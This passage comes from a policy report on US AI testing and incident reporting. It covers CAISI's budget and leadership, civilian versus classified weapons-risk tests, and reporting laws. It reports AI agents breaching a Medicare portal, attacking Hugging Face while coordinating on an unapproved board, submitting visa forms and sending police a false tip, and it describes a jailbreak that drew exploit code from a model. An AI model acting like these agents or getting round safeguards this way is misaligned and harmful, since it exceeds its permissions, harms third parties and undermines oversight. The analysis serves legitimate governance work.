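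| Cyber | The institute for open tests and the NSA for classified ones | The NSA's director decides whether a model passes the threshold |

For biology, then, the main arrangement still visible to the public is CAISI's voluntary agreements with companies. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, says the agreements allow the institute to test companies' models for "priority national security capabilities". According to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the institute also studies whether hostile actors could use models to develop chemical or biological weapons. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST wants money for the institute to "lead U.S. testing" of commercial AI, including for these threats. But a budget request gives the institute no authority over the Energy Department's laboratories, and the money depends on Congress.

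Companies that make DNA to order are a separate line of defence, because someone trying to produce a dangerous virus may need to buy from them. They can check customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Under the federal framework of 2024, scientists who spent federal research money were to buy from companies that screened their orders, but private buyers faced no such condition. In May 2025 Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Biden's memorandum had also asked agencies to develop better screening tools, but NSPM-11 ended that instruction.

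Tests of AI models should influence this screening. If a new model could help a customer disguise a dangerous order, the sellers would need to know before criminals did. None of the public documents gives CAISSI or a national laboratory the job of warning the sellers.

In February 2026, four senators from both parties introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would put the institute into law and require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological and radiological threats, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would also create sites for testing AI at the national laboratories. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sees the institute's tests as a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. That approach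 works well for a bank or hospital that uses AI, but for weapons risks somebody would first have to decide which regulator should use the tests.

### The condition of CAISSI

Much of this depends on CAISI, whose leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department, which might have helped with the nuclear laboratories, but he resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman has been acting director since then. He is technically qualified, as an engineer and former university dean, but he also runs the Commerce Department office that oversees CAISI.

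The institute has also stopped publishing its model assessments. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop while the government carried out Trump's new order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, Hindustan Times). The White House had already made the institute take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

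The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found on 8 November that the institute still wasn't publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. A pause of a few weeks would have been reasonable while the agencies agreed what was secret, but this one has lasted longer. In October, the institute joined the NSA and CISA to publish advice on agents that act without instruction. It can still issue general guidance, but people outside government can no longer see what it finds in a particular model.

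According to two anonymous former officials cited in the same report, CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The report does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The story is plausible given the events of June, but it is much weaker evidence than the changes of director. Nobody outside knows whether "report" means sending a weekly summary or asking for permission.

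Sources also disagree about the institute's annual budget, with some giving $10 million and others $15 million. The correct figure is $10 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill* quotes Congress's explanation of the 2026 spending law, which sets aside "up to $10,000,000". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the same amount for each of the previous two years. NIST's budget office uses a figure of $11 million.

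Transformer's $15 million figure includes half of a $10 million loan from a government fund for new technology, because it spreads the loan over two years. The loan will not recur each year. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* shows that the project began in July 2024 and had committed about $6.2 million. The choice of figure also explains why Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much money, while the Associated Press says about eight times.

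Whether the budget is $10 million or $15 million, it has to pay for cyber tests, weapons tests, studies of Chinese models and work on standards. Much of the technical staff is excellent, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. But a small team with these duties could test only a few models in depth, especially if each biology test needs specialists from several fields.

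### Would being closer to the White House help?

Supporters of a closer relationship argue that the institute was already being ignored. When the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, Fall was reportedly briefed on what they could do, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before it went offline. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among people with influence over the President, including his chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary. An institute without access to those people can't do much with good evidence.

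Closeness could also bring the institute more money. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in July that the institute "can certainly benefit from more resources". The administration has asked for $28 million for 2027, more than two and a half times the current amount, even though it wants to cut NIST as a whole. One House bill would allow $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million.

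However, NIST's budget office requested the $28 million in June, months before the reported change, so the request cannot be a result of the new relationship. The people who want more money for CAISSI also disagree about what it should do. Kratsios told Congress in January that it should concentrate on standards, which is what NIST does best. A large budget for standards would not necessarily lead to more tests for biological risk.

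Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that hurt a favoured company. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks the administration should explain decisions this important in public.

Britain's AISI kept publishing despite its closeness to the government. Its chief technology officer also advised the Prime Minister, and both roles were public knowledge. Its directors' warning to Burnham appeared within a day. At CAISSI, the reported relationship is informal, the office involved is unknown, and publication had already stopped. A permanent director, a larger budget and a return to publishing would be good signs that the White House wants a stronger institute, but CAISSI had none of these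 by early November.

### What secret knowledge adds to a test

The best argument for classified testing is that the tester knows what to look for. If a model gave advice on an obstacle that defeated a past weapons programme, a civilian chemist might find it unremarkable, while someone who had read the programme's secret history would recognise it as the one piece of advice that mattered. Intelligence about groups now seeking weapons can also show that a model teaches the one skill a group lacks.

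The questions can also be dangerous in themselves. A detailed test paper on weapons would tell a reader which steps experts consider difficult.

How much these points matter depends on the weapon. Much of the crucial nuclear knowledge is secret by law, so a civilian team without special clearance could not write a realistic test. In biology, much of the relevant science is published in ordinary journals, and many of the people best able to judge it work in universities and hospitals. Classifying all the biology tests would exclude some of these experts, including foreign scientists, to protect a smaller body of secrets. Chemistry is somewhere in between.

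Civilian testing has the advantage that outsiders can find its mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how people evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that tests used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who doesn't check the steps can miss a serious error. In a long laboratory procedure, for example, one bad instruction may make every later step useless. A classified team could also notice that its tests overlook such errors, but fewer people would be able to point this out.

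Publication also helps people without security clearances. Hospitals planning for an outbreak and DNA companies deciding which customers to check need to know roughly how much easier AI has made an attack. CSET accepts that a government may want to conceal a new capability temporarily while it prepares, but warns that too much secrecy could cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. That mistrust could encourage another country to start its own biological weapons programme.

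The events of June weaken the usual form of this argument, though. CAISSI was a civilian body both before and after the halt. Its civilian status allowed it to publish but did not protect it when White House officials told it to stop. The NSA, an intelligence agency, has published advice on AI. Who can suppress a finding, and whether that person has to give a reason, matters more than whether the tester is civilian or classified.

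An institute could announce which model it tested, what kinds of people took part, how much the model helped them and whether the developer fixed the problem. It could still keep the questions and answers secret, as British testers do with their methods of defeating safeguards.

### A civilian front door with secret laboratories behind it

Biden's memorandum tried to combine the benefits of civilian and classified testing. A company would bring its model to one civilian office, the AI safety institute, which would run the unclassified tests and arrange for scientists with security clearances to run the classified ones. The classified laboratories would share their results with the institute, which would tell the company what to fix. The TRAINS Taskforce was meant to bring the same agencies together.

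This is probably the best arrangement for biology, where neither side knows enough alone, but test results could still arrive too late. The memorandum gave NNSA up to 30 days after receiving a model to complete its initial nuclear tests, and gave agencies up to another 30 to share results with the institute. The full 60 days is twice as long as the government's early access under the June order, so a company could launch its model before the institute learned of a problem.

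The company also has to get the model into a secure laboratory. Its engineers may worry about theft, while the laboratory may refuse to let them watch the test. Afterwards, the testers might be allowed to say only that the model had failed on a chemical question. The company could then block too much, which would frustrate chemists with legitimate questions, or block the wrong thing. A few employees with security clearances at each company would help, if they were allowed to tell their colleagues enough to change the model.

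Some members of Congress would solve the problem by moving the institute to another department, and have discussed Energy, War and State. Energy is the most promising for testing weapons risks because it has laboratories and large computers. A move would also take the institute out of Commerce, which exists partly to promote American business, and that could conflict with a finding that delays a product. But the Energy Department is itself building AI for national security, and an institute inside it might gradually classify all its work because the offices around it do. The House bill provides for a study of moving the institute out of NIST. That is a sensible start, because in the short term a move would use up the time of a very small staff.

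Private auditors are another possibility, and the White House Accord already requires companies to hire them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what role that leaves for government testing. The clearest role is in testing for weapons risks, because a private auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures but usually cannot know what a foreign weapons programme lacks. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the government won't simply wait for companies to say they have done their work. If the Force means this, it should begin with weapons risks.

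To find out whether a divided arrangement works, officials could have the institute run its open biology tests on, say, ten models and a national laboratory run classified tests on the same ten, with neither team seeing the other's results. If both teams identified the same two or three models as dangerous, the government could use the cheaper open tests on every model and save the laboratory's time for doubtful cases. If the laboratory found dangers that the institute had missed, a good result in the open tests would be poor grounds for reassuring the public. If the classified tests never changed a conclusion, they would be hard to justify.

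One of the ten models should be an older one whose dangerous abilities specialists have already established, and the testers should not know which one it is. This would show whether either team could miss a known problem. Officials should also record how many days pass before the developer receives usable advice, then have the testers try again to check whether the fix worked.

Someone outside both teams would have to check the results. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, could assign auditors with the necessary clearances and publish the number of problems found, missed and repaired without revealing any test questions. It should also compare the secret findings with the institute's public summaries, especially when a finding would have delayed an important American product.

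## What companies must report, to whom and how fast

Government testers usually see a model shortly before its release. Several of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened earlier, while companies were training or testing agents on their own computers. No department could respond until someone told it about the incident, and the responsible company's staff were best able to do that. The rules on when they must report, and to whom, therefore matter as much as which department leads.

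### Three incidents and how long the news took

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company had known about the breach for a month by then, and that it emailed the news to a general public inbox. The breach had therefore gone unnoticed for nearly eight weeks.

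Until that email arrived, Australian officials had no reason to check the portal or ask whether the agent had visited other government sites. An urgent warning sent to a public inbox may also remain among complaints and routine questions until someone recognises it. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

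OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible, and published a technical report 37 days later, on 26 August.

OpenAI also notified the European Union, but the date does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how long the authorities waited. The gap between 16 and 20 July also matters, because police who hear of a break-in will look for a criminal, when the most useful step may be to phone an AI company and have it switch off its agents.

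In the third case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk (2026), which cites the New York Times. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) states that Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

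The public waited between four and a little over five months counting from May, or between one and a little over two months counting from the last applications in August. The government may have known sooner.

At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic detected the tip.

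A legal deadline normally starts when a company discovers an incident, so it can shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard after about 57 days instead of 84. In Philadelphia, the same rule would have shortened the delay by a few days at most.

A reporting duty on its own could give companies an incentive to look less carefully for incidents, since they don't have to report what they never discover. Governments that want to learn of incidents early also have to require developers to monitor their agents.

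### The duties on paper

The table sets out the main duties on developers of advanced models, along with a pending federal rule for companies that suffer cyberattacks.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
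| EU code of practice | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | The same bodies | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | None of its own, but the Act's fines still apply |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
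| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | DIGIT, a new state office | 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| American federal law on AI developers | No clear duty to report an agent that breaks out | None | None | None |
| Federal rule on critical infrastructure, pending | A substantial cyber incident at a company in one of 16 critical sectors | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | A subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court |

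The deadlines in the code of practice start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, that will from the start of 2027 set a 72-hour deadline.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Each requires companies to report to an authority in the EU or the United States, which may or may not inform the country whose website an agent has entered. Even if OpenAI had reported to California on time, the Australian health department would have depended on California officials to notify it.

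The federal rule on critical infrastructure, which would implement a 2022 law, also suits a different kind of event. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects it to take effect early in 2027. Companies would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, though many small businesses would be exempt.

This duty falls mainly on the victim. A bank could report that an intruder had entered its network, but it could not explain why an agent at OpenAI had ignored instructions. The developer would have that explanation but might have no duty to report it. CISA would receive the report about the break-in. Another office might receive one about the agent, but someone would still have to notice that both concerned the same event.

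### Why Hugging Face fell below California's threshold

Californian officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from an AI governance think tank. The definition in SB 53 makes this easy to understand. A critical safety incident has to be one of four things:

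- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

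The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nobody has suggested losses on that scale. The attack could still fall under the law if officials concluded that the agents had deceived someone and that the risk of catastrophe had risen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, but agents that coordinate without permission have not necessarily deceived anyone. The officials may have had further reasons, but the law's wording alone supports their answer.

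A high threshold spares the state thousands of trivial reports. However, three of the four grounds for reporting apply only after harm has happened, so the law would produce few reports that could help prevent harm. The company is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies, and a narrow definition makes it easy to decide that it does not.

New York and Illinois have shortened the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours while keeping essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout by the end of November had clearly met that definition. The shorter deadline makes no difference for incidents that fall outside it.

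Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, find another gap in New York's law, which identifies frontier models by the cost and computing power of their training. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with it, so requiring developers to report incidents would not reveal such an attack. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain. They would also judge risk by how independently an agent acts, what tools it has and where people use it.

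The European definition is unclear in a different way. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside the Act's four kinds of harm. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the attack anyway. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, which may clarify how much detail a company must give when its duty to report is itself debatable.

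### The American guidance of 16 October

A much broader definition exists, but only in voluntary advice. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and include measures that keep people in charge.

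An event can be a control incident even if nobody is hurt and the agent affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. All three incidents appear to be control incidents. Hoefer reaches the same conclusion about the visa applications, which most people would not call a cyberattack.

A control incident originates with the AI system, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. The agencies give examples that involve no hacking, such as an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it was told to leave alone. The agent's developer and the owner of a damaged machine could therefore each have information to report about the same event.

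The word "uninstructed" leaves out cases where a criminal tricks an agent into, for example, attacking a power company. The agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. This distinction helps researchers who study disobedient agents, but the power company needs the same urgent warning whether or not the agent was instructed, so the wider reporting system has to include both kinds of attack. According to Hoefer, the Super Intelligence Force is looking at this wider range of events, including breaches, hacks and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards.

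According to the advice summarised in National Law Review (2026), a company should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including third parties the agent only passed through to reach its target. It should first meet its legal duties, such as reporting to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre about control incidents and near misses, and explain what the agent did without permission and why. Under this advice, OpenAI would have contacted the owner of the Medicare portal directly.

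It is sensible to send reports to both CAISSI and the NSA, because this combines CAISSI's engineers with the NSA's intelligence. But CAISSI no longer publishes its assessments of models, so companies may wonder what it will do with their reports. The guidance also leaves severity scores for future work. Without a common scale, one company may report every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file, while another reports only successful break-ins.

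Companies don't have to follow any of this advice, but National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for what a reasonable developer does. Customers could write them into contracts, insurers could ask about them, and courts could compare a company's conduct with them after an accident. This would give the advice some force, though mostly after harm has occurred.

### The case for making companies report

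Supporters of mandatory reporting cite incidents that companies did not volunteer. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, adds that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

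These examples must understate the problem, because nobody can list the incidents that stayed hidden. They also show that a company's willingness to report is not enough. OpenAI was willing to tell Australia but wanted to finish its investigation first, and a company that investigates itself can always delay its report by extending the investigation.

GovAI published seven recommendations in September 2026:

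1. Make companies report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and a company's internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent reliably to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which limit a company's legal liability if it reports candidly and early.
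7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The first two would have made the most difference to what governments learned in 2026. Many of the known incidents happened during tests and hurt nobody, so reporting them could have given governments a warning before any harm was done. GovAI also points out that recent incidents became public through independent researchers, government evaluators, the victims and the AI companies, even though several places already had reporting laws. Part of the problem is therefore what those laws cover.

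A way to trace agents could shorten the part of the delay that deadlines do not affect. If the operators of the Medicare portal had been able to identify the agent in June, they could have called OpenAI instead of waiting for OpenAI to call them. An agent trying to hide might remove or fake its identification, so tracing would work best for agents that stray by accident, as the one with the visa forms seems to have done.

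An independent investigation takes longer than a notice and serves a different purpose. OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack. GovAI thinks they identified concrete lessons, but the investigation's limited scope left important questions open. EU law does not require an outside investigation of such incidents or make developers routinely share what they learn with competitors, so another company could repeat OpenAI's mistake without breaking any reporting rule.

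The Trump administration sounded close to this position in October. After Anthropic's disclosures, the Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, said on 17 October that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, and cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He did not announce a penalty for failing to report.

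### The fear that penalties will silence companies

Anthropic's experience also supports the opposite argument. The company found the visa applications, told the government and published an account, then received a public warning and a demand to help the affected organisations. A competitor that had found something similar and said nothing would have received neither. The demand for help was reasonable, but an executive at another company might still have wrongly concluded that it was better to say nothing.

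Candid reports also create legal risk for the companies that write them. As Hoefer explains, a good report states what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers already knew. Other developers need these facts to avoid the same mistake, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove negligence. If the report could be used in court, the company's lawyers will make it short and vague.

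FDD (2026), a policy brief on Gold Eagle, predicts that companies will be similarly hesitant to share information about software flaws. They may also fear competition law problems and damage to their reputation, according to the brief.

The 2015 US law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed on 1 October 2025, though Congress has since revived it. Lawyers at the firm WilmerHale warned that the lapse might reduce sharing by as much as 80 per cent, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). This is the best figure available, but it is a forecast. The lawyers advise companies on this kind of risk, so they know companies' fears well but may overestimate them.

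Fear of liability probably doesn't explain most of the silence. Fischer and Presta argue that companies currently bear little responsibility when their agents break out, because American computer crime law depends on what a person intended. Companies can still face civil lawsuits and consumer protection cases. But if the legal risk is already low, companies that keep quiet are probably more worried about customers, investors and bad headlines, which immunity would not address.

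Confidentiality might do more to encourage companies to report. California already exempts critical safety incident reports from public records requests, so a company can inform the state without making the report public. But people outside government then can't see whether officials responded. A regulator could publish a short notice with the date, the type of incident and the number of organisations affected, and keep the technical details confidential until the repairs were finished.

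### The liability advice of 12 November

On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force shifted from threats to incentives. Officials at a White House meeting urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, according to Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying Bloomberg's report. They thought that agencies' older standards for punishing companies after an attack might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing important information. Bloomberg cited an unnamed official because the meeting was closed to the public.

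Reports differ on which companies would benefit from liability relief. Bloomberg presented the advice as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies attacked because AI has overwhelmed their defences. Reuters similarly describes officials discussing how critical infrastructure companies could report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences.

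Two of the three accounts therefore suggest that the relief is meant for victims, which also fits the stated reason better. A bank with sensible defences in 2025 may find them inadequate against a model from late 2026, and punishing it for not foreseeing this would be harsh. That reason hardly applies to a developer whose own agent carried out the attack. If the relief is meant only for victims, it may lead to more reports of break-ins, but it will not give OpenAI or Google any new reason to report.

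The advice also has legal limits. A federal agency can decide not to bring a case, but it cannot stop a customer from suing or a state from enforcing its own law. Shorouk News also reports that, days after the White House Accord, the Federal Trade Commission had begun preparing for possible action against AI companies over product safety. The commission's chairman belongs to the Force and attended the November meeting. Before advising a company to talk, its lawyer would want to know which policy the commission will follow.

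In July, South Korea's financial regulator approved a narrower immunity, according to MLex (2026). It covers computer outages that arise while financial institutions test their security with AI or install security fixes. Banks often delay fixes because a faulty update could interrupt payments and bring a penalty. The immunity removes the fear of a penalty for work the regulator wants done, but does not excuse weak defences in general. American agencies could likewise protect the act of reporting and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

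### Joining a safe harbour to a duty

Governments can both require companies to report incidents and protect those that do, as GovAI recommends. A voluntary safe harbour mostly attracts companies that are already willing to report. A duty to report without any protection also covers reluctant companies, but it encourages them to say as little as the law allows. Under a combined rule, a company would have to report, would gain some protection by doing so promptly and truthfully, and would lose it if it hid the incident.

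The American law on critical infrastructure incidents takes roughly this approach. Covered companies will have to report to CISA once the final rule takes effect. To encourage them to report on time, the law generally bars regulators from punishing a company using information they obtained only from its report, and it bars plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence in court. If a company doesn't report and CISA has to issue a subpoena, the authorities can use the company's answers against it.

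The protection covers the report but not the underlying event, so someone whose data an AI agent has stolen can still sue using evidence from other sources. This is much easier to justify than a general 12-month pardon, which might let a careless company avoid punishment without disclosing anything useful.

A similar rule for AI developers would need to require two reports. In a short first report, due within perhaps 72 hours, the company would state which systems the agent had entered, whether it had stopped and whom the company had warned. The company would explain the causes in a second report some weeks later, which would receive most of the protection. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have told Australia about the Medicare portal in August, while still investigating.

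In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules to public purposes. A victim that has to fix a vulnerability needs to hear about it within hours, probably directly from the developer, while researchers looking for patterns can wait a month. Companies could send CAISSI a monthly summary of near misses, so that individual reports don't overwhelm its small staff, and report sooner any near miss that revealed an immediate danger.

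Under the combined rule, a company could still report trivial details early to gain protection for something worse that it already suspected, so the protection should cover only what the report disclosed. Officials would also need to exclude deliberate wrongdoing from the protection. Companies would also have to discover an incident before they could report it, so the same law should include GovAI's recommendations on tracing agents and keeping data.

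### Emil Michael's protocol and the missing evidence

At its first meeting, which Semafor dates to 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design the American reporting process. According to Hoefer, AI companies would use the process to notify federal officials of breaches, hacks and other incidents.

On 12 November Michael described progress towards national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. He was working with the companies on the protocols, according to Bloomberg's source. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump* (2026) noted that Reuters had reported no decisions and no timetable. It was unclear from the government's statement whether reporting would be voluntary, which sectors would have to report, and whether the new legal protection would replace the 2015 law or add to it.

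The protocol's text did not appear to be public as of early December. Until it is, companies can go by Clayton's demand for immediate disclosure, the voluntary guidance and the state laws, but they have no single federal office to report to.

Michael could help settle the argument over penalties by requiring three dates in every report: when the incident began, when the company discovered it and when it told the government. If most of the delay comes before discovery, as in Philadelphia, better monitoring would help more than a larger fine. If companies discover incidents quickly but then spend a month consulting lawyers, a deadline or a safe harbour would make a difference.

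Estimating how many incidents companies never report is harder. Outside auditors could search a random sample of agent logs without knowing what a company had reported, then compare the two lists. Suppose companies report 30 incidents in a year and the auditors find 20, of which 12 are also among the 30. The companies reported 60 per cent of what the auditors found, which suggests a true total of around 50. Both groups will tend to find the obvious incidents, so the real total would probably be higher. But the estimate would be much better than a count of newspaper stories, and officials could see whether it changed when the rules changed.

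Officials could make that comparison if some agencies adopt the advice of 12 November and others do not. Supporters of liability relief should expect protected companies to report a larger share of incidents even without a new duty to report, while supporters of compulsion should expect little change until companies face a penalty for not reporting. Officials would need to collect the first figures before the relief takes effect and count incidents by the broad definition in the October guidance. They would learn little from New York's new law alone, because its definition may produce no reports.

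The Department of Homeland Security may already have evidence of whether the 2015 law's legal protection encourages companies to share cyber threats. It runs the main hub for sharing them, so it should know how many reports it received before, during and after the lapse of October 2025. A fall anywhere near 80 per cent would be strong evidence that the protection matters. That finding may not fully apply to AI developers, who risk more embarrassment when they report their own misbehaving agents. If Congress lets the law lapse again in December, the department could repeat the comparison.

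## From a technical warning to a decision

Once a report reaches the government, officials have to decide whether it justifies shutting down a service or taking a model off the market. Suppose testers tell a minister that a new model can probably break into hospital networks. The minister will ask how sure they are, whether older models can do the same, and who has the legal power to act. If nobody has agreed in advance who answers those questions, the decision will be delayed while officials find out.

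### Why a warning can stall

The evidence is usually uncertain. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a network without defenders in 3 of 10 attempts. Officials could reasonably have disagreed about whether that result proved danger or justified more tests.

A threshold agreed in advance should prevent such arguments, but officials can also disagree about where it lies and whether a model has crossed it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Uncertainty about thresholds also weakens cooperation. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough together to prevent an imaginary climate disaster. Cooperation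 collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold for disaster lay, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate.

Officials also fear false alarms, because recalling a harmless model will anger customers the next day. Most warnings are not followed by harm, so officials who wait will usually face no consequences. Waiting can therefore be safer for the official even when it is more dangerous for the country. But Mengesha notes that false alarms also do damage, by eroding credibility and creating pressure to relax the standards.

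Secrecy slows the response further, because the engineer who could disconnect a power station's computers may lack the clearance to read the warning. When no office is in charge, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. Mengesha expects that in a crisis the companies and agencies would either be talking to each other for the first time or know little about how the others make decisions. Some of the vagueness about what would trigger action is deliberate, because a company that never commits to a trigger keeps more freedom to bargain with regulators.

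### Two models offline within a day

A government can also act very fast without settling any of this. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The two products share an underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. The timeline below combines Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) with Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

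| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models. According to a source close to the company, it had told the government several times beforehand and nobody had objected. |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company. |
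| 12 June, about 5.20 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrived. |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lost access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The department allowed certain American organisations to use Mythos 5. |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access the next day. |

Anthropic and the government disagree about the evidence. Amazon's researchers had used a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that it had received only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same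 exploit code. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

Officials gave a different account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

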